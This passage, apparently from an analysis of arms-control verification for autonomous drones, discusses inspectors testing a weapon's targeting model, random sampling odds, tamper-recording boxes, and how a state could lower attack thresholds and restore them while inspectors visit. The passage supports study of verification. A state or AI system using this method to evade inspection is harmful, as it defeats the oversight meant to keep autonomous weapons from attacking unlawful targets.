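Instead of relying on the reported threshold, inspectors could show images to the weapon and record which objects it would attack. But they would also learn something from each result about how to fool the model. A convincing test would take about 1,500 images of non-targets, as many as the army's own testers need, and few armies would let a rival test a weapon that thoroughly if they expected to use it against that rival.

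### Changes made after the inspection

An inspection shows only what a weapon contains at the time. Suppose a state has 1,000 drones and has secretly lowered the threshold on 50 of them. If inspectors examine 50 drones at random, and the state cannot alter any in the meantime, they have about a 93% chance of picking at least one altered drone. But loading a policy file may take a minute, so the state could restore the threshold to 0.95 on the altered drones while the inspectors are at the gate and lower it to 0.60 again after they leave.

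The glass boxes reduce this problem by recording each attack, not just the weapon's condition during a visit. They work only on weapons that the state has registered and fitted with them, and a state at war might turn inspectors away. They are also poorly suited to one-way drones like those in Zaporizhzhia. Such a drone would destroy its box on impact, and the ones in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna to transmit the record first.

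Gubrud and Altmann also thought that states would struggle to cheat because a militarily useful autonomous weapon would probably need extensive development and testing, which are hard to hide. This argument still partly holds for a new weapon, although the reported trials in Ukraine suggest that states can do some of the testing in combat. It barely applies to lowering the threshold of an existing weapon, which requires no factory, test range or new equipment.

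States may obey a rule that nobody can verify. Gubrud and Altmann point out that several agreements without compliance measures are regularly respected, including the CCW's ban on blinding lasers. But blinding lasers cause distinctive injuries that doctors can recognise, whereas an attack caused by a lowered threshold may look exactly like an ordinary mistake by the model.
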